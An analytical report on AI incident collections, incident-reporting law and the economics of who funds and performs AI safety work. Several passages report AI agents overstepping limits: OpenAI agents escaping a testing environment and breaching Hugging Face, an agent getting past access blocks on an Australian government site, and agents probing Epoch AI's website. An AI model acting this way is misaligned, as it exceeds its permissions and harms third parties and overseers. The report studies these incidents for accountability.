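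Some AI incidents happen repeatedly. A translation program may make the same offensive error for thousands of people, and many crashes involving one car model may look identical in press reports. The database can group such events as variants of a known incident if the system, cause and harm are all similar. Editors sometimes keep them separate, such as when grouping would hide differences between the places or people involved.

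Harm to society may not be visible in any one person. Incident 348 covers a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any particular viewer was harmed, but editors included the case because of its possible effect on politics.

Editors often can't find out which system was involved or whether the harm would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues point out that a legal duty to report wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a company may not have kept the necessary logs.

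These choices greatly affect any total. A scandal that affected thousands of families and a single faked video of a politician can each count as one incident.

### One editor's share

The database publishes a leaderboard of the people who submit reports. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database listed these three at the top:

| Contributor | New incidents | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 902 | 3,336 |
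| Anonymous | 156 | 934 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 417 |

McGregor (2026) reported in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the American standards agency NIST, that the database held 6,173 reports in mid-May. Atherton's share of that total is 54%, which is slightly too high because the leaderboard is about two months newer than the total. The database was adding about 50 incidents a month, with about four reports per incident, so roughly 400 reports may have arrived in between. Including them would lower his share to about 51%.

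His share of incidents is similar. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July, and 902 is 56% of that.

The Gini coefficient must also be very high. Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters in 2024. If "Anonymous" is treated as one more contributor and everyone outside the top three is assumed to have submitted the same number of reports, the coefficient is 0.74. It would be higher if those others contributed unequally, or if newer contributors with few reports were included. The coefficient for employers of technical safety staff was 0.50, but that compares organisations, not people.

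These figures measure the cataloguing of incidents, not the original reporting. Atherton, for example, did not uncover the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. By 2024 the reports in the database came from about 1,200 websites, so the original reporting is much less concentrated than the cataloguing. The database ranks submitters, authors and websites separately.

Editing has become more concentrated. In 2023 Atherton, Lam and two colleagues wrote a post about their work as editors. The site now names only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors, and McGregor's talk listed Atherton as the only member of the editing team. Atherton has also written every regular roundup of new incidents since March 2024.

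Having one main editor makes the records more consistent. Paeth and colleagues found that people classifying the same incidents disagreed even after repeated attempts to clarify the instructions. But one editor's interests can also visibly change the data. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a review of the 148 incidents added from May to July, Atherton (2026) explains that manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. Fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in his category for political influence.

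Atherton warns against treating clusters of incidents as evidence that a country, such as Kosovo, has suddenly become a centre of AI disinformation. His search also filled a gap, since international media had largely ignored the Kosovo cases. The guide acknowledges that rich countries, famous companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented, so Kosovo's earlier absence from the records is not good evidence that it had few incidents.

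The same batch shows how much depends on the definition of safety:

| Atherton's category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records | 19 |
| Robots and vehicles | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Other privacy, identity and reputation harms | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar risks | 11 |
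| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Most of the cases relevant to loss of control are among the 11 on agents and cybersecurity, about 7% of the batch, and some of those 11 are about people using AI to attack others. The database covers many kinds of harm involving AI, so Atherton's share of it is weak evidence about who studies the risks from the most capable models.

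### Paying for the database

Demand for the database has grown faster than its income. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), an appeal published in January, reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November, the site transferred as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database would use. In December, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped. McGregor wondered whether some of the new users were AI agents.

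Running the database means paying for hosting and for people who find and label incidents, fix the software and develop better ways to classify events. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, became a partner in 2024 and provides substantial support. The database's site lists four engineers at the institute and two incident editors.

McGregor hopes to find philanthropic money for new projects but doesn't think it suits maintenance. A foundation can pay for a new classification scheme and see a finished product a year later, but an editor who keeps old records accurate has nothing new to show it. McGregor invited anyone who could prove him wrong to get in touch.

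McGregor would prefer to get steady income from the industry that sells advice and software for managing AI risks. Some of these companies already benefit from the database's reputation. When he searched Google for its web address, their advertisements filled the first page of results. In January the Responsible AI Collaborative announced a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by the compliance company Trustible.

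Sponsors get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. This could create a conflict of interest if, for instance, a sponsor wanted more coverage of an industry it sells to. The risk seems smaller than it would be with AI developers as sponsors, since the database records their failures. McGregor limited the trial to independent safety and compliance organisations.

### Other collections

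The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds and classifies events using data from Event Registry, a news database. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

The totals differ partly because the OECD's includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm, while the AI Incident Database keeps most potential harms in a separate category. The OECD monitor is also automated, so it can process far more news than one editor can read.

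But some of the OECD entries are duplicates. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the monitor created at least three entries about the breach:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) covers the attack from 11 to 13 July.
- OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds a customer account at another company.
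- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions four other platforms.

The AI Incident Database has one main record of the breach, Incident 1604. One example can't show how common duplicates are in the monitor, but they seem especially likely when a major story develops over several weeks.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also indexes public reports. According to Paeth and colleagues, it covers similar material to the AI Incident Database but uses different methods. Other collections are narrower, such as one for political deepfakes and one for lawsuits about AI.

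MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. It uses language models to classify them under five schemes, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). MIT also directs people with new reports to that database's submission form, according to the Repository's *How is AI harming us?*

| Collection | Where its cases come from | Collects independently? |
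|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Automated processing of news | Yes |
| AIAAIC repository | Public reports | Yes |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | No |

A rise in both the AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker is therefore a single piece of evidence. Atherton's search in Kosovo would affect both. The MIT tracker still adds classifications for incidents that volunteers and researchers haven't had time to label. Its staff recently compared eight language models with expert reviewers to see how reliable these classifications are.

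Even the three independent collections share much of their raw material, since they all rely heavily on the news. If journalists never hear about an event, it probably won't appear in any of them. When journalists become more interested in AI, all three may grow even if harm doesn't. The OECD notes that incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

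A count of incidents also cannot show whether a technology is becoming safer. In his talk, McGregor gave the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road, so the total number of crashes could still rise.

### Developers as reporters

Developers know about some incidents that outsiders would struggle to discover. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Atherton's batch from May to July contained 11 incidents involving agents or cybersecurity at any company. Some of OpenAI's cases may have been too minor to count as incidents, but the comparison suggests that a developer's own records can add a lot to what outsiders collect.

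Those disclosures can come late. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Information Age reported that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The database also recorded the breach well after the event. It lists the breach as Incident 1707, and its numbering had reached only 1,618 by the end of July.

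A developer may also fail to notice an incident. OpenAI took a week to notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A duty to report promptly would be of limited use here unless the company also had to monitor its agents well.

Once a company notices an incident, it usually has better evidence than a journalist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent could use, and give them to investigators on request. Without the logs, an investigator might know that an agent deleted a file but not whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a malicious one or ignored an order to stop.

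Organisations involved in incidents already supply some of the database's material. One record cites the UK AI Security Institute's own report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cyber tests. Of the five latest reports on the database's home page in mid-November, only one came from a news agency. The others came from a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall, a New York medical school that had found a misuse of patient data, a Slovenian medical association whose member was impersonated, and the research group Epoch AI. Five reports are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the database doesn't depend entirely on the press.

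The victim of an AI incident may be unable to confirm which models caused it. Epoch AI reported that AI agents run by the safety-testing company Trajectory Labs had tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. It did not name the models or their developers because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

### When safety data becomes evidence

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share the data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concludes that this mostly hasn't happened and blames liability law.

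His argument starts from how product liability lawsuits work. The person suing has to show that a defective product caused harm, and the company may have to hand over relevant internal documents, a process called discovery. Suppose an engineer writes an honest account of how a chatbot encouraged a user to hurt himself and what the company could have done differently. Colleagues could use the account to prevent another case, but the user's family could also use it in court, which they couldn't do if the company had never written it.

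Companies' legal risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, when roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

McGregor has spoken with many companies and governments, so his explanation deserves some weight, but he doesn't measure how much liability reduces reporting. Companies might also stay silent to protect their reputation or trade secrets, or because collecting incidents costs money and nobody requires it. OpenAI published its cases despite the lawsuits, so liability evidently doesn't prevent all disclosure. California's later suit over the Hugging Face attack could still make other companies more cautious about disclosure.

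Many companies already collect similar information under other names, such as user complaints and bug reports. McGregor recommends that they also study incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the findings into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it wouldn't improve the public record. It might also make it harder for injured people to prove their case, a drawback he doesn't discuss.

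Powerful companies also have reason to oppose governments collecting evidence about the harm their products cause. McGregor points out that the American consumer safety agency fought hard for its authority to publish data on dangerous products, and that this authority is still contested. He therefore suggests starting with security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system. Companies already share information about software vulnerabilities because they all benefit from fixing them.

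Recording only attacks on AI systems would be easier to achieve, but it would miss many incidents. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion wouldn't qualify, because nobody attacked the AI system. Neither would most wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match.

### Duties to report

Like the Californian, New York and Illinois laws described earlier, the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which developers and deployers must send to national authorities. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires reports of algorithmic discrimination, which fits better under a broad definition of safety.

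McGregor notes that the European and Californian duties apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases. They probably would not cover most of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch, including the typical scam or faulty court filing. Official reports could therefore add detail about a few serious events without replacing the public collections. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale did not yet exist.

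A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard", "misuse" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects difficult negotiations over the definitions and thresholds. NIST's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of workshop slides, goes further and recommends a mandatory federal collection of first-hand reports that officials could investigate. It also recommends a separate channel that removes identifying details, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of retaliation.

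Proposals for AI incident reporting are usually modeled on aviation. McGregor attributes much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past accidents, and argues that people report failures because they expect the industry to learn from them instead of punishing someone. He thinks AI companies don't yet have that culture. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest why an engineer might hesitate to report a failure.

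A confidential channel could keep an engineer's name from their employer, but the employer could still face a lawsuit over what the report revealed. Protecting companies as well would require limits on how courts can use the reports, and people harmed by AI might reasonably object to those limits.

Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous than in an industry with many similar companies. Only a few developers train the most capable models, and a useful report might have to describe an unusual model, test or security system. Others in the field could quickly work out which company it came from, and perhaps who wrote it.

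## Why most organisations leave safety work to others

The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, but by 2024 only 96 people had submitted reports to it under their own names. Economists would expect a gap like this wherever people can use something without helping to produce it.

### Public goods and free-riding

The modern theory of public goods begins with a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson on "collective consumption goods", which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). The right amount of such a good depends on everyone's benefit added together. If a safety test costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of five companies, the group should pay for it, but no company would do so alone.

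Later economists added a second condition, that it is hard to stop anyone from using the good. A published technique for making models safer meets both conditions. A secret technique meets only the first, because its developer can keep it from rivals. But even secret safety work produces a public good if it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

People free-ride when they benefit from a public good without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an eighteenth-century example from David Hume. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand people can hardly do so because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

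In *Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) explains that when some members of a group have much more at stake than others, the one with the most to gain may find it worthwhile to provide some of a shared good alone. Everyone else then receives the same amount for free and has no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". He and Richard Zeckhauser found the same pattern in military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), they argued that NATO's members would spend too little in total and that the larger ones would pay more than their proportional share.

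AI safety research seems to fit the theory fairly well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the benefits of research spill over to others, while whoever does the work bears the costs up front. It concludes that developers probably do too little exploratory safety research.

### Five developers and one contributor

A small model shows how concentration and under-supply can arise together. Suppose five developers benefit from the total amount of safety work, G, whoever does it. Each unit costs 1 to the developer that contributes it. If developer i contributes $g_i$ units, its benefit minus its cost is:

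$$v_i \ln(1+G) - g_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how much the developer has at stake, which is 20 for the first developer and 5 for each of the other four. The logarithm means that each extra unit of safety work helps less than the one before.

The value of one more unit to a developer is the derivative of its benefit, v/(1 + G). A developer keeps contributing while this exceeds the cost of 1. The first developer, with v = 20, therefore stops when G reaches 19, while a smaller developer with v = 5 stops when G reaches 4.

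If the first developer supplies 19 units of safety work, one more unit is worth 5/20, or 0.25, to each of the others, so they contribute nothing. No other division of the work is stable. If the smaller developers supplied 4 units between them, the first would add 15, and the smaller ones would then save money by stopping.

The total amount of safety work that is best for the group depends on the benefits to all five developers. Their stakes add up to 40, and 40/(1 + G) equals 1 when G is 39, so the best total is 39. The developers do about half that much. The first developer has half of the total stake but does all of the work, so the top-1 share is 100% and the Gini coefficient is 0.8, the maximum for a group of five.

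The loss in net benefit is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in work. Net benefit is 100.8 when the developers act alone and 108.6, or 8% higher, at the best total amount of work. This result depends heavily on the logarithmic benefit function. If later units of safety work were more valuable than under that function, for instance because they prevented a catastrophe, the loss could be much larger.

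The smaller developers could pay the first one to do more, but they may not agree to a split that looks fair. If all five split the cost of 39 units in proportion to their stakes, each smaller developer would pay 4.9 and end up with 13.6, less than the 15.0 it gets by free-riding. Everyone gains only if each smaller developer pays between about 1.5 and 3.5 and the first covers the rest.

Olson thought small groups could often reach such bargains, because each member notices what the others do. There are few frontier developers, so there is some reason for optimism. For instance, the companies that signed the non-binding White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

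Spreading the stakes evenly would make the shortage worse. If each developer had a stake of 8, the total stake would still be 40, but together they would produce only 7 units of safety work instead of 19. If they shared that work equally, the Gini coefficient would fall to zero, so a less concentrated field can produce less safety work.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves the general result that, when only total effort matters, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That party may not be the one with the lowest costs. Suppose one of the smaller developers could do safety work at half the usual cost. Its ratio would be 10, still below the first developer's 20, so the first developer would still do all the work, at twice the necessary cost.

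### Who contributes when budgets are limited

In practice, several companies do safety work. The all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that each developer's willingness to pay doesn't change with how much money it has. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) drops this assumption and lets each party divide a limited budget between a public good and its own consumption.

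For example, suppose three developers have budgets of 70, 50 and 30. Each wants to maximise the product of its spending on its own business and the three developers' total spending on safety. In equilibrium, the first contributes 30 to safety, the second 10 and the third nothing, for a total of 40. The two contributors each have 40 left for their business. The third has only 30 and does best by spending all of it on its business.

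Bergstrom and his colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium under quite general conditions, and that small transfers among contributors don't change the total. If the first developer gives the second 5, the budgets become 65 and 55. The first then cuts its contribution to 25 and the second raises its own to 15, so the total is still 40. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that the total stays the same only if the transfer is among contributors and all of them can still afford what they were spending on themselves.

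Larger transfers can change who contributes. If the second developer transfers 20 to the first, the budgets become 90 and 30. The second then stops contributing, the first contributes 45, and total contributions rise by 5. Here too, greater concentration leads to more of the public good.

However, the theory doesn't describe charity well. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that the theory predicts the share of people who contribute will fall towards zero as the group grows, but millions of people give to charity. Andreoni concludes that the model needs other motives for giving. AI safety presents a similar puzzle, since thousands of researchers publish papers on it.

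### Best effort, weakest effort and total effort

So far, one unit of safety work has been as useful as any other. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three kinds of public good by how individual efforts combine:

| Kind of good | What determines the result | Closest example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Incident records |
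| Best shot | The largest contribution | A new safety technique |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Safe deployment by every firm |

A new safety technique is close to a best-shot good. Once someone publishes a very good way to stop models from helping with cyberattacks, the second-best method adds little. It is usually efficient for only the lowest-cost contributors to work on such a good, so a high top-k share is not in itself a sign of waste. However, Hirshleifer found that best-shot goods are more under-supplied than ordinary public goods. Safety research also isn't purely a best-shot good, because a second group can usefully check the first one's results.

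Safe deployment is closer to a weakest-link good, because one carelessly released model could harm everyone. If each of the five developers in the worked model pays for its own precautions and only the lowest level counts, the smaller developers stop at 4 and the first has no reason to go further. The group's best level is 7 each, where 40/(1 + x) equals 5, the cost of one more unit at all five. The developers reach 57% of the best level, compared with 49% when total effort counts. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that under-supply is milder for weakest-link goods.

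But it is only the most favourable outcome. Any lower level is also stable, including zero, because no developer gains by being more careful than the least careful one. New entrants can lower the level further. If a sixth developer with a stake of 2 joined, it would stop at 1, and so would everybody else. The example exaggerates the danger from small firms, however, because a weak model can't do as much damage as the most capable one.

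The value of incident records depends mostly on the total effort contributors put in. Each new case adds something, although a tenth report of the same crash adds little. Many contributors can therefore be useful at once, and if one country puts in too little effort, careful work elsewhere doesn't fill the gap.

Laboratory experiments support the ranking, but people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory implies. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) asked people to contribute under all three rules and found that free-riding was least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods.

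### Private benefits

Contributors often get rewards that free-riders don't. Olson calls these selective incentives, and gives the example of professional associations that offer their members journals, certification and insurance. Similarly, anyone can read a safety paper, but only its authors can list it in a job application.

For a company, the most direct private benefit of safety work is a product that more people want to buy. A chatbot that invents fewer facts, for example, is safer and more useful. Publishing research may also help a company hire scientists who want their work to be known, and a good reputation may make regulators less suspicious. These last two benefits are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much they affect companies' decisions.

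Private benefits need to be large to turn a free-rider into a contributor. When the first developer in the worked model supplies 19 units, a smaller developer would contribute only if private benefits covered more than 75% of its costs. If they covered 80%, each unit would cost it a net 0.2, and it would want a total of 24 units. It would then supply all 24, and the first developer would stop contributing. A company's private benefits can therefore matter more than its stake in the public good.

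Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models developers who choose whether to pay for safety, users who choose whether to adopt their products, and media that may investigate at a cost. In the model, good reporting helps users avoid unsafe products, so more developers make safe ones. Users then stop following the media, unsafe developers take advantage of their trust, and the cycle starts again. Safety can also fail to spread if it costs too much or if reporting is too unreliable.

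Concern about reputation can also discourage companies from publishing. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reason not to study or publicise problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation. According to their paper, company research teams have moved closer to product teams and share fewer of their findings.

### Predictions and evidence

If these incentives matter, outputs that reward their producer should be plentiful, and those that mostly help others should be scarce:

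| Output | What the producer gains | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| University papers | Jobs, promotion, citations | Plentiful |
| Company research that improves products | Sales, fewer public failures | Plentiful |
| Documentation of data, costs and weaknesses | Some customers' trust, but also criticism | Scarce, except where customers want it |
| Incident records | Little for outsiders, possible lawsuits for companies | Scarce |

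Such predictions are easier to make after seeing the evidence, so agreement with the findings supports the theory only modestly.

Safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences have multiplied since 2019, and most of the recent ones have no known connection to a safety organisation or funder. No organisation took part in more than 5% of the papers, whereas we would expect a few to dominate if free-riding were the only influence. Academic careers are a likely reason, since university researchers get credit for a paper even if a company benefits more from it.

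Commercial incentives only partly explain which topics companies study. Companies publish relatively more on hallucinations than on misinformation, which makes sense if they care about sales. But they also publish little on medicine, although hospitals would presumably pay for safer products. Interpretability was the most common topic in the conference papers, and its commercial value is less obvious than that of alignment training.

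Companies' documentation practices support the prediction about customers. The three companies with the highest scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly sell to other businesses. A business that builds on a model has more reason to ask how it works than someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday. Reporting on environmental impact, which attracts criticism and probably few customers, has nearly disappeared. However, one of the three, AI21 Labs, scored poorly on social impacts, so openness with customers doesn't extend to every subject.

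Incident records are scarce, as expected, but Olson's theory also suggests that whoever has the most at stake would do most of the work. Insurers, governments and frontier developers all seem to have much more to gain from good records than a small non-profit does, yet one of the non-profit's editors submitted more than half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Incentives don't explain why he does this work, although they can explain why others don't.

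OpenAI's decision to publish cases of its agents misbehaving, despite the legal risk, is also surprising. The company may have expected the cases to leak, or wanted to influence how people saw them.

### Developers in a race

Free-riders can wait for others to do safety work. Developers in a race also give up engineers and chips that could be making their next model more capable if they do it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious rival. In the worked model, if racing doubled the cost of safety work, the first developer would supply 9 units instead of 19.

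*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow the team down. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each team minds a rival winning. It is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

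Counterintuitively, the danger in the model is also greater when the teams know more about one another. A team that knows its rivals are close behind has a clear reason to cut precautions, while one that is unsure might leave them in place.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate. The firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. They always race if the risk is low, and slow down for each other if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable.

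Restraint is harder to maintain when a firm can develop an AI model in secret, because it can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. The two theoretical models differ on information mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions only once, so they can't punish a rival for cheating or reward it for slowing down. Real developers release AI models every few months and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic. Their result implies that developers share an interest in system cards and outside evaluations that reveal what each company can do.

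*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that rivals may stop voluntarily. In the paper, firms facing a shared danger choose when to stop developing. Their latest stopping point moves back as the prize depends more on being ahead. If the initial danger is high enough, they stop immediately.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well try to win.

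This could explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers of AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be more careful without falling behind. In this model, a credible promise by one firm to slow down can also lead its rivals to slow down.

### How much of the race is free-riding?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates free-riding on other companies' caution from the desire to win. In his main scenario, three developers each put half of their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all kept to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

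Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The minimum reduction is:

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

N is the number of developers, and r is how much they discount a month's wait, which Gan sets at 0.25%. π is the prize for leading the market, as a share of the industry's final value, and κ is how strongly arriving early improves the odds of winning it. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A developer will therefore wait a month only if doing so cuts the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the period, by about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule would require a cut of only 0.25 points.

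The first term covers free-riding. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the minimum from 0.25 to 0.75. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5, so in this scenario the wish to win matters far more at the margin than free-riding does.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 75% chance and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that developers would race at the assumed speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the minimum falls to 1.7 points, and the contest accounts for slightly more than half of that. The calculation is best read as an estimate of how strong competition would have to be to explain a race this fast.

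Caution by a single developer helps less than a common rule. If one of the three developers adopts the slower pace, the other two cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from a rule that binds everyone. But Gan finds that rivals may speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result about promises does not always hold.

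More safety work can also encourage developers to go faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but research on capabilities rises from 50% to 75%. Developers therefore use some of the benefit of safer methods to go faster. The White House accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast developers can go.

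### What the racing models leave out

Most of the new models are of little help in predicting who will produce safety research. Gan fixes the amount of safety research each developer does. Developers in his model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose the amount, they would move computing power from customers to safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption and leaves modelling the decision to invest in safety research to later work.

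In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their own precautions, but these protect only the team's own system. Rivals can also use a published safety technique, so a racing developer might hesitate to share one that would also improve rivals' products.

Other models come closer to describing free-riding on knowledge. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may release products too early to gain an advantage, or hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a general developer that invests in a model's safety before a specialist adapts it, and a regulator that sets minimum safety levels. If only the specialist has to meet a minimum, the general developer may be able to leave some of the safety work to the specialist.

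Universities and non-profits don't compete in the AI market, so they have no market lead to lose by working on safety. This could be one reason most technical safety staff work outside the frontier developers, although it doesn't show how much safety work those companies would do without competition.

### Similar companies, different contributions

Incentives explain differences between developers least well. In the model with budgets, contributors with the same priorities differ in their contributions only by as much as their budgets differ. Companies of similar size should therefore do similar amounts of safety work, and larger ones should do more. But McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, OpenAI had 15, and Meta, a far larger company than Anthropic, had only 5. His figures are rough, but counting errors alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

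The theory could still hold if Anthropic has a larger stake in safety than other companies, for example because its leaders think a catastrophe is more likely or have built its reputation on safety. This may well be true, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence for a company's stake is how much it contributes. An independent measure of that stake, such as a survey of leaders' beliefs or of what customers would pay for safety, would make the theory testable.

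Chance may also decide which of two similar companies does the work. Suppose two developers have stakes of 20 and 19 in a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. If the second has already produced 18 units, the first gets a net benefit of 58.9 by relying on them and 40.9 by producing its own 19. The reverse arrangement, in which the first does all the work and the second none, is equally stable. Varian shows that even when total effort counts, a party that moves first can sometimes commit itself to doing nothing and leave the work to the other. A developer that hired few safety researchers early on might therefore continue to rely on one that hired many.

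But companies change their behaviour too quickly for these models to explain it fully. Meta's score on the Transparency Index fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, while Amazon's barely changed. Meta's stake in AI safety probably didn't change that much in a year. Its managers' decisions are a more likely cause, and none of the models includes them.

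## Who pays for safety work

Non-profits that study or test frontier models have little to sell, so donors pay for much of their work. Most of this money comes from Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025.

### The largest funder's share

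Papers usually name their funders, so acknowledgements are one way to measure how concentrated funding is. In the three-conference count of safety papers, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants and closed in August 2026, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. Open Philanthropy has 87% of the credits among these three funders.

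Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 whose text was available. The search covered known safety funders, so it would probably have missed funding from university salaries or national science agency grants. Coefficient Giving dominates specialised philanthropy, but most academic safety papers don't acknowledge its support.

Adding up the money gives a similar ranking. These are the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026:

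| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
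| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five others | about $17 million | about $53 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of funding falls from 72% in 2025 to an expected 54% in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The Gini coefficient falls only from 0.71 to 0.70 as the number of funders with recorded giving rises from eight to thirteen, because several of the additional funders are small. Corrected for the small number of funders, it falls from 0.81 to 0.76. By any of these measures, funding is far more concentrated than technical staff, since the largest employer had 8% of the staff.

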